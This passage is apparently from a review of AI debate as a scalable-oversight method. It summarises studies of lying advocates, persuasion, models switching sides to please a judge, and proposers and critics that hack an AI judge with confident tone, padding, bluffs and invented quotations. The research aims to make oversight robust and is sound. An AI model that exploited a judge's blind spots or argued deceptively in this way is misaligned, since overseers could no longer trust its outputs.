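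If both advocates choose well, the true side contributes 4⁵ = 1,024 and the false side 4² × 2³ = 128. A judge who started at 50/50 ends with odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the truth, or a probability of 89%. If the honest advocate finds only two of its strong facts, the judge stays at 50%, and if it finds only one, the judge ends at 33%.

More preparation time would help the honest advocate here. The organisers would have to give the liar the same extra time, because they don't know who is lying, but the liar has already found its best facts. Extra time helps much less against an obfuscated argument, because the honest advocate may not be able to find the flaw with any search it can carry out.

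A weaker honest advocate also makes mistakes, and a stronger opponent can exploit them. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, one honest debater misread part of the story, and some dishonest debaters persuaded the judge that the honest side had lied. Partly for this reason, the researchers did not tell judges to punish every exposed falsehood as harshly as possible. They expect that penalty to become more useful as debaters get stronger. If the debaters are unequal, though, the penalty could fall mainly on the weaker one.

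Rhetoric is the hardest advantage to offset with evidence. In the example with five facts each, suppose the liar's eloquence makes each of its facts seem twice as strong as it is. The liar's contribution rises from 128 to 4,096, and the judge ends up giving the truth a 20% probability even though the honest side has presented its best case. An equally eloquent opponent would cancel the effect. A less eloquent one has to move the dispute to something the judge can check, where style makes no difference.

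Honest advocates may naturally be somewhat more persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more convincingly for positions that match their own beliefs. But that study used subjective questions, so the advantage went to whatever the model believed, and on a factual question that belief could be false. Training a model to win from either side might also remove the advantage.

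### Scoring the reward for telling the truth

When an advocate picks its own side, the judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to the advocate's incentive to tell the truth. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose scoring the incentive directly. Let *p*ₜ be the probability the judge gives to the advocate's answer when the advocate argues for the truth, and *p*𝒻 the probability when it argues for the falsehood. The agent score difference is

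ln *p*ₜ − ln *p*𝒻.

If the judge believes a truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29.

They think its main advantage is that it applies to any oversight protocol. One of their examples of how judge accuracy misleads is OpenTrust, a protocol in which the judge always agrees with an advocate that is usually right. OpenTrust's agent score difference is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, because a lie would have worked just as well.

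When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so *p*𝒻 = 1 − *p*ₜ and the two measures agree. When the debaters are unequal, the two probabilities need not add up to one, and the new score can show whether the stronger debater still gains by being honest.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The advocates were stronger models, some with a calculator. For the results, they replaced the logarithms with a formula based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(*p*ₜ − *p*𝒻) and ranges from −2 to 2.

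| Protocol | Average score |
|---|---|
| Judge decides alone, and the advocate scores by agreeing | 1.24 |
| One speech from one advocate, with no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but its lead over the unaided judge was small. In the simultaneous debates, the scores imply that the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 85%, compared with 81% when deciding alone.

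Consultancy did far worse than a single speech. The researchers suspect that the judge's questions gave the consultant more opportunity to mislead. But the instructions also differed. The consultant was told that its only goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether its answer was correct, while the single-speech advocate received the same instructions as the debaters.

They also report that debate rewarded truth more when the advocates were more capable, in line with Khan and colleagues. This is weaker support than it seems, because the study had only five advocates and measured capability as an advocate's expected score, weighted towards whichever side scored higher. In a simultaneous debate between copies of the same advocate, that measure and the reward for truth both depend on the judge's probability for the right answer, which means much of the trend follows from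 the definitions.

The researchers recommend also examining the lowest scores in future work, because a protocol that rewards truth on average could still reward a rare but catastrophic lie.

### Inferring expertise from who argues better

A judge who cannot follow the arguments may still notice which advocate argues better. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can justifiably trust one of two experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice may be able to. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, so the novice can rarely accept a conclusion by checking the premises and seeing that they support it.

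Goldman suggests an indirect way for a novice to judge between two experts. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other never offers one in return. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but the better performance may be a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

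Both steps of this inference are doubtful when the experts are AI advocates. An advocate trained to win can offer an apparent rebuttal to every point. The step from knowledge to truth assumes that experts defend what they believe, but an advocate with an assigned side defends that side regardless, and one that chooses its own side will choose the truth only if the truth is likely to win.

The table of unequal advocates shows that a win by a much stronger advocate is weak evidence that its answer is right. When matched advocates debate, the winner is right 76% of the time. When an advocate with a 400-point rating lead wins, it is right only 56% of the time, because it would probably have won from either side. When the weaker advocate wins, it is right 89% of the time. A judge who knew the ratings could allow for this, but a novice who has seen only one debate cannot tell whether the winner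 succeeded because of its case or its skill.

Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence: agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts, such as credentials, their interests, and their track records. Agreement adds little if the other experts are copies of the advocate, a case Goldman compares to a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Interests don't help a judge choose between two advocates who both gain by winning. Track records are more useful, but to check them someone has to find out the right answers to earlier questions.

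An overseer can detect a mismatch between the advocates without knowing any right answers, by having them debate the same questions again with sides swapped. If the same advocate usually wins from both sides, the verdicts depend more on who is arguing than on which answer is true.

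## What the advocate knows about the judge

An advocate that wins whichever side it argues may be better than its opponent at predicting how the judge will react, without knowing more or reasoning better.

### One judge and three kinds of advocate

Suppose the debate is about the story of the captain who blamed a failing engine to hide a plague. The judge doubts that a captain would lie to her own crew, and the advocate arguing that there was a plague can make only one argument.

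An advocate with no model of the judge makes the argument that it finds most convincing itself. For example, it might argue from a ship's log that the engine had already been repaired. The argument is sound, but the judge loses track of the dates.

An advocate with an accurate model of the judge knows what the judge doubts. It quotes the captain's letter together with an earlier scene in which she fears that news of a plague would start a mutiny. The judge now sees a motive for the lie and accepts the answer.

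An advocate with a wrong model of the judge can lose despite having the same evidence. If it wrongly thinks the judge suspects a forgery, it uses its speech to explain how the letter reached her brother. If it wrongly thinks the motive is obvious to the judge, it quotes only the letter and leaves out the scene the judge needed. Similarly, in Irving and Askell's informal debate about theoretical computer science, the honest expert lost because they never noticed that the judge had misunderstood the question.

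The engine advocate can also use an accurate model of the judge. If it knows that the judge trusts official announcements, it quotes the captain's announcement and adds that she has always been frank with her crew, whether or not that is true. Without such a model, it might give a technical account of the engine that does not persuade the judge.

To see how these cases combine, suppose the judge starts at 50/50. If an argument is suited to the judge, it multiplies the odds of the plague answer by 8 when it supports that answer, or the odds of the engine answer by 4 when it supports that one. An unsuited argument leaves the odds unchanged.

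| Who predicts the judge accurately | Probability the judge gives to the plague |
|---|---|
| Neither advocate | 50% |
| Only the liar | 20% |
| Both | 67% |
| Only the honest advocate | 89% |

An honest advocate needs an accurate model of the judge as much as a liar does. If the honest advocate ignores the judge while the liar doesn't, the judge ends at 20% instead of 67%.

Without an opponent, the advocate's accurate model of the judge is of little use to the judge. A lone advocate would leave the judge 89% confident in the plague when assigned the plague and 20% when assigned the engine, an average of 54%. Adding an opponent that predicts the judge equally well raises this to 67%, but only because this particular judge finds the argument for the truth stronger. If the judge trusted announcements so much that the liar's argument multiplied the odds of the engine by 16, two advocates with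 accurate models would leave the judge 33% confident in the plague, and the judge would do better if neither advocate knew anything about the judge.

An advocate can safely have an accurate model of the judge if its opponent knows the judge about as well and has a reply that the judge will accept. No reply helps against a fixed error, such as a number that the judge always misreads in a disputed sum.

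### Predicting a listener from scratch

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill directly with a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three proposals. The persuader knows all the proposals' effects but cannot state anything false, and the listener knows only some of the effects. To win, the persuader must reveal some of the missing facts and hold back others, and the right choice of facts depends on what the listener wants and already knows. The listener was a program that chose rationally but, like the naive judge in disclosure theory, inferred nothing from what the persuader left out.

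When persuaders could see what the listener wanted and knew, o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, won 78% of its games, while people won 22%. When persuaders had to find this out by asking, people won 29%, and o1-preview did not do significantly better than the 10% expected by chance. The language models seldom asked the necessary questions.

The 78% also shows that verifiable statements can mislead. The game is designed so that a listener who knows all the facts always chooses a different proposal from the one the persuader wants. So in every game the persuader won, true statements had led the listener to a choice it would not have made with full information.

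Persuading real people may require less skill at working out what the listener thinks and wants. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 did worse than people when it had to discover what a programmed listener wanted. With human listeners it did as well as people or better, even though it asked less about what they thought and disclosed more facts. Designers can also add this skill to a model. *ToMAP* (2025) describes a persuader with two added modules, one to predict the listener's counterclaims and one to predict their attitude.

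### Choosing a side to suit the judge

An advocate free to pick its side can also use what it knows about the judge to decide which answer to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models do this. They asked four models 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, repeating and rephrasing each one. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated each model's consistent answer as its belief. One question was whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass.

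Each model was then given a description of a judge whose character conflicted with the model's belief, and was asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side this judge would presumably favour, but they rarely switched without a description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they expected no opponent, while o3 and GPT-4o switched more often when they expected one.

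If the advocate picks whichever side the judge already believes, the judge learns nothing new about the question from that choice. This is a problem for any protocol that relies on the advocate's choice of side, such as open consultancy.

The advocates were also wrong about the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the character described to them and had instructions to be objective. Carro and colleagues did not measure whether switching made the advocates win less often. It may have, because all four models had higher Elo ratings when defending their own beliefs than when arguing against them.

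The models may have won more often on the side they believed because the judge, itself a language model, shared most of their moral opinions, not because they argued that side better. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whichever model defended it, and did so about 85% of the time in debates. GPT-5-chat's ratings of the arguments also fit this explanation. Without knowing which side each model believed, it tended to rate the arguments that a model had made against its own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported than those it had made for that belief.

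The second speaker also had an advantage when it could read the first speaker's argument before replying, and won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. It could respond to what the judge had just read, and its opponent could not reply to its final speech. Simultaneous speeches remove this advantage, and the researchers showed the judge each simultaneous debate in both orders.

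### Judges who start with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges with real beliefs about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims first alone and then after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. The average for consultancy hides large movements in both directions:

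| Judge's first answer | Side the lone advocate argued | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 49% |
| Wrong | Right | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19% |

These figures imply that judges accepted the advocate's side 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. A lone advocate arguing for a falsehood persuaded about half of the judges who had correct answers to abandon them. Only 40% of judges with mainstream views kept a correct answer against such an advocate, compared with 61% of sceptics.

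The opponent helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Debate was not clearly better at correcting errors. Of the judges who began strongly confident in a wrong answer, a third changed their minds after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

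The study is a limited test of debate against mistaken beliefs, because the sceptics started out almost as accurate as the others. A person's general view of the pandemic does not determine how they judge a narrow claim, such as whether cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Sceptics' accuracy rose by seven percentage points after debates and five after consultancies, but the study was too small to show whether this difference was real.

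Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o play judges with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right after 78.5% of debates in which both advocates knew the judge's profile and 77.3% of those in which neither did. The similar results could mean that each advocate's knowledge of the judge cancelled the other's, or that the profile was of little use to either. The simulated judges were also imperfect substitutes for the people they imitated, agreeing with them only about two-thirds of the time after reading the same debates.

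### What personal details add

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a profile of the listener makes an AI more persuasive. In the experiment, 900 people debated social and political questions for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who had no such facts. Without them, the increase was 22% and not statistically significant.

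The original article concluded that personal information had made GPT-4 more persuasive. But in a September *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported an error in that comparison. The estimated increase in the odds was 49% (95% confidence interval −3% to +128%, *P* = 0.07), so the experiment does not establish that personal information helped.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation had a small but real effect. In it, 76,977 people in Britain talked with language models. The researchers tried several forms of personalisation, from telling the model the person's opinion and reasons to training it on data that also included nine personal and political details. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no form of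 it added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

The corrected interval is wide enough to include a very small effect, so the two studies are compatible. A profile may add little partly because a conversation already shows what the listener objects to. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed 200-word message, though it can also make more claims in a conversation.

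Wrong information about a reader can make an appeal less persuasive, even where correct information doesn't help. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, had GPT-4.5 write short appeals for charities. Some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were tailored to a very different reader, and some were generic. In the second experiment, readers rated the generic appeals 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, the correctly tailored ones 4.93 and the wrongly tailored ones 4.55. The first experiment showed the same pattern.

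The donation results were slightly different. In the second experiment, correctly tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones, while wrongly tailored appeals raised about as much as the generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise warns that people's ratings of a persuader may not match its effect on what they believe or do. A generic argument may still be safer for an honest advocate that isn't sure who the judge is.

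### Persuasion training and factual accuracy

An advocate doesn't need a profile of the judge if it knows what persuades people in general. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the predictor picked one.

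With open-weight models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Other ways of making models more persuasive reduced accuracy more. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combinations of model and method estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

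The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The more persuasive models made more claims of every kind, and accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Training of this sort can produce lies without favouring them, because it rewards whatever persuades the listener and does not separately reward accuracy.

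Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up, so listeners did little to correct false claims. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

In the same experiments, AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite human debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters then practised against the AI and saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. This feedback improved their results by one point, which was not statistically significant. But when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

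These were mostly questions of political opinion, and nobody argued the other side, so the conversations resemble consultancy more than debate. They suggest that the most useful thing for an advocate to know is an error most judges make, which is to be impressed by a large number of claims whether or not they are true. Strict length limits, which most debate experiments impose, make this error harder to exploit. An opponent can also expose false claims, but may not have room to answer a dozen in one speech.

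### How far the judge trusts the advocates

The judge's beliefs about the advocates also affect what it can learn from them. In a small version of the disputed sum, the two halves of a list add up to 50 and 41. An honest claimant states these sums and a total of 91, while a liar states 50, 42 and 92. Both totals match their halves, so the two sets of figures look equally good to the judge. Even if the debate continues down to a single entry, nearly every sum in the transcript remains unchecked.

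The judge has a reason to believe those claims only if a competent challenger let them pass. Suppose that half of all stated sums are false and that the challenger never disputes a true one. An undisputed sum is then true 99% of the time if the challenger disputes 99% of the false ones. If it disputes only 10% of them, the figure is 53%, which tells the judge almost nothing new. The judge therefore has to know that the challenger could have disputed a false sum, just as a buyer interpreting a seller's silence has to know that the seller could have spoken up.

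This makes it hard to start training. Inexperienced challengers miss most errors, so a judge who rules by honest belief should give undisputed claims little weight. The claimant then gains nothing by splitting the sum, and each further claim gives the challenger something to attack. The claimant may do better to state a total and refuse to elaborate. The challenger gains little by exposing a mistake, because when both sides make mistakes constantly, one mistake is weak evidence about whose total is right. The advocates may never learn the strategies that would justify the judge's trust.

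If training has worked and the claimant, who picks its answer first, is nearly always right, a judge who knows this will believe the claimant and regard every objection as a probable lie. The challenger then gets no reward for finding a real error, so the claimant can go back to lying. Assigning the two answers at random, as most experiments do, avoids this because the judge has no reason to favour either side in advance.

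People tend to trust a capable model too much. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and an artificial language. After researching the questions online, the participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. The study did not test debate, so it doesn't show how much an opponent would have helped.

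A judge can follow a fixed rule instead of relying on its own level of trust, as in the debates that Barnes and colleagues divided into rounds. The judge treats undisputed claims as true and rules against a claimant who offers no support for its total. Splitting the sum is then advantageous from the start of training, if the advocates know that the judge will apply the rule.

The rule's reliability depends on the challenger. If a claim goes undisputed, the judge can infer at most that the challenger did not expect to win by disputing it in the time left. Even an honest challenger may expect to lose whichever step of an obfuscated argument it disputes.

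## Training advocates to win over a fixed judge

An advocate trained on a judge's verdicts learns a model of that judge, even if nobody describes the judge to it. The advocate tries many arguments, the judge accepts some, and training makes the accepted kinds more common. If the judge tends to accept some kinds of argument for bad reasons, training makes those more common too.

Suppose a model gets 70% of its mathematics problems right, and a judge accepts 80% of its right solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts 65% of all its solutions, and would accept 80% if the model learned to solve every problem. But suppose the judge accepts 90% of solutions written in an assured tone, right or wrong. Adopting that tone would then raise acceptance more than perfect mathematics would, and it is much easier to learn. Once the model always writes this way, right and wrong solutions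 earn the same reward, so nothing in the training keeps the model accurate.

An opponent might prevent this judge hacking by showing the judge what the tone conceals. But the opponent is trained on the same judge's verdicts, so it can learn the judge's errors too.

### Training debaters on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make the judge more accurate. A 2023 attempt at Anthropic had found no significant gain.

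Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and they argued about stories that the judge could see only through quotations. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had first tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Without tuning, it sided with a lone advocate 72% of the time, although half of those advocates were defending wrong answers. The judge then stayed fixed while the debaters trained:

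1. When it is a debater's turn, the model writes two versions of the speech.
2. The debate continues to the end from each version.
3. The judge's average final confidence in that debater's side becomes the version's reward, *r*₁ or *r*₂.
4. Training pushes the model towards preferring the first version with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

If two speeches receive rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, the training target is to prefer the higher-reward speech 80% of the time. No step of the training uses the correct answer to the question.

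The untrained debater won 31% of its debates against versions from other stages of training, and the fully trained one won 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points over the same period. Training a lone advocate also made it more persuasive, raising the share of cases in which the judge accepted its side from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones. The trained consultant seemed to quote less than before training, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then used GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, as a second judge. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, so much of what the consultants had learned apparently worked only on the judge they had trained against.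 An overseer can compare judges in this way to test for judge hacking without knowing any right answers.

Refutation contributed little to debate's advantage over a single consultant. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant and 77% of the time after a debate. Seven of those nine points came from hearing both sides. Accuracy was 72% when the judge's separate verdicts on two opposing consultants were combined, and 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together. The judge was also just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could reply. The researchers suggest that the last two points may come from the training itself, because unsupported claims persuade less when the judge can compare them with a better-supported speech.

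### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Verified quotations gave those debaters an honest way to improve. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied debate without such quotations, in a setting where the judge sees the whole problem. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained models on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. They used the answers to measure the judge's errors but kept them out of the debate training.

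A single model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both the proposer and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems reserved for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues chose this pairing to imitate a developer who uses the previous generation of models to train the next one. Each debate had four steps:

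1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer earns *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so one side gains only what the other loses. For comparison, the researchers also trained a proposer without a critic, and another whose reward was based on the true answers.

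They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let *TP* be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *FN* the right ones it rejects, *FP* the wrong ones it accepts and *TN* the wrong ones it rejects. The coefficient is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. An invented case with 70 right and 30 wrong solutions shows why the researchers preferred it to judge accuracy:

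| | Before judge hacking | After judge hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 60 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 71% |
| Correlation with the truth | 0.52 | 0.15 |

Judge accuracy falls by only nine points because most of the solutions are correct. The correlation shows that the judge now barely distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiment as a fall in this correlation during training.

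### The peak and what came after it

On the test problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the proposer alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

of the gap between an AI judge and the true answers. The percentage is less precise than it looks. The figure for true answers comes from a single training run, and moving it by one point in either direction would change the result to 37% or 57%. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

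The results after the peak matter more than these two points. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. One trick unrelated to mathematics appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, although the judge had not changed. With a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth held steady for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

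A developer with an answer key could stop training when accuracy peaks. Without one, the developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising as accuracy falls. People want an AI judge for tasks that have no answer key, so a method that stays accurate is more useful there than one with a slightly higher peak.

Some of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, which could delay judge hacking even if the critic did nothing. But accuracy with a critic levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not decline afterwards. Longer runs would show whether debate prevents the decline or only postpones it.

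Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the proposer hacked the judge faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The stable runs all limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic began hacking the judge, which favoured longer critiques. The critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think the critic has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the proposer must write one that withstands any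 attack.

They accept some of this imbalance because, once training ends, they discard the critic and use the proposer's first answer. They can tolerate a critic that sometimes lies, as long as the pressure improves the proposer's solutions. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible whatever the facts.

The critic did not stay honest when told to. In most runs, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, because a critic gets no reward for persuading the judge to accept a solution. Kenton and colleagues found that critics with these instructions ended up behaving just like critics told to attack. Both kinds pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped and quibbled over the wording of problems.

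Under the length limit, an error that takes 300 words to explain may go unexplained. Even so, Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the debaters.

Human judges may need similar protection. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, padding a speech shifted verdicts by an estimated 11.1 percentage points, more than jargon, fallacies or anchoring did. But the study was too small to establish the effect of any one technique.

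### Weaker judges and truthful critics

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. A lone proposer hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the proposer answer the critique slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to what the ordinary judge had achieved with a critic alone. The extra turn did not help the ordinary judge, presumably because its verdicts were already staying accurate without it.

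The weak judge's critic relied largely on bluffs and invented quotations, and the proposer responded with the same tactics. The extra turn still helped. The judge focused more closely on the mathematics when it saw both sides' arguments, and the proposer's original solutions improved.

In another test, the proposer started with instructions to give wrong answers. Its accuracy began much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test. A model that had learned a deceptive goal in training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

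The critic's rewards had stopped rising early in the main runs, so the researchers tested whether it could do better if its reward depended on the true answers. They froze the proposer and trained only critics. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers, but had trouble learning to convey this to the judge.

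Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to sway. If no critique changes the verdict, every critique earns the same reward, and training has nothing to reinforce. The task was also harder than that of an ordinary critic, who only attacks, because a truthful critic must sometimes defend the solution. And because the judge rules on the final answer, which could be right even if the reasoning is flawed, it may have to work out alone whether the answer is correct.

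### Why similar experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which debate training made judge hacking worse. It also trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but the judge's verdicts became much less reliable. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers.

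A proposer can improve under such a judge because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the right attempts still score above average, so training reinforces them. Improvement stops only when the judge accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate.

Several differences in design could explain why one judge deteriorated and the other didn't. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other experiment used easier problems, which its model had nearly mastered at the start, so the experimenters had to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find and more to gain from confident but unfounded objections. The critic in that experiment could also write several hundred words at a time, and it spoke last in the version where the judge deteriorated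 most. In the DeepMind team's own runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to hack the judge. Both experiments relied on single runs or small sets of runs, though, and nobody has varied these features one at a time.

A third experiment casts doubt on whether the critic needs training at all. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, working with outside collaborators, replaced training with selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker judge scored every pair. Choosing the best of *n* random draws then imitates training, with a larger *n* standing for more of it. The solution ranked *k*th from the bottom of the 50 gets chosen with probability

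(*k*/50)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/50)^*n*.

The top solution has a 2% chance when *n* = 1 and an 18% chance when *n* = 10. The researchers could separately apply the same pressure to the critic by favouring the critiques that hurt the proposer most.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, but critiques chosen at random worked just as well as the most damaging ones. Arcadia Alignment saw no significant benefit from optimising the critic on programming, grid puzzles or formal proofs. The DeepMind team, by contrast, reports that an untrained critic did no better than no critic in preliminary runs, and concludes that the proposer and critic must train together.

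A difference between selection and training could explain this. Selection can only pick from what the model already writes, one question at a time. A proposer in training keeps changing, so it can learn what an unchanging critic always misses, just as it learns what an unchanging judge always misses. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect tricks that work on every question, and that a trained critic may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit an untrained one. The main experiments also covered just 28 questions, too few to rule out a small effect.

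### Errors that advocates can find

A follow-up comment on the Arcadia post reports that extra critiques helped mostly because averaging over them made the judge's score less variable. Averaging reduces only random errors. If a judge has an 80% chance of being right on each reading of a question, independently of the other readings, the majority of nine readings is right 98% of the time. If the judge instead always misjudges the same 20% of questions, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

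A predictable error does more damage, because advocates can steer the debate towards it, as the claimant did with the misread entry in the disputed sum. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that advocates can exploit human judges' blind spots in the same way.

Training is good at finding the judge's errors because they carry over from one question to another. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of training problems to a fifth, a proposer trained on the true answers did clearly worse on new problems, while one trained on the judge's verdicts lost much less of its reward. They infer that learning to persuade the judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics. A weakness in the judge may be much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A few exploitable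 training problems could therefore be enough to teach a proposer a habit that works on all the others.

### Arguments that survive some wrong judgments

One response is to accept that judges have blind spots and to design a protocol that tolerates a limited number of them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written for the same institute, UK AISI, starts from the assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. The protocol gives the critic an extra power:

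1. The critic picks a rule that marks certain questions as untrustworthy. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions.
2. The debate goes ahead, and the judge consults people as usual.
3. Whenever a marked question comes up, the critic can replace the human answer with any answer it likes.

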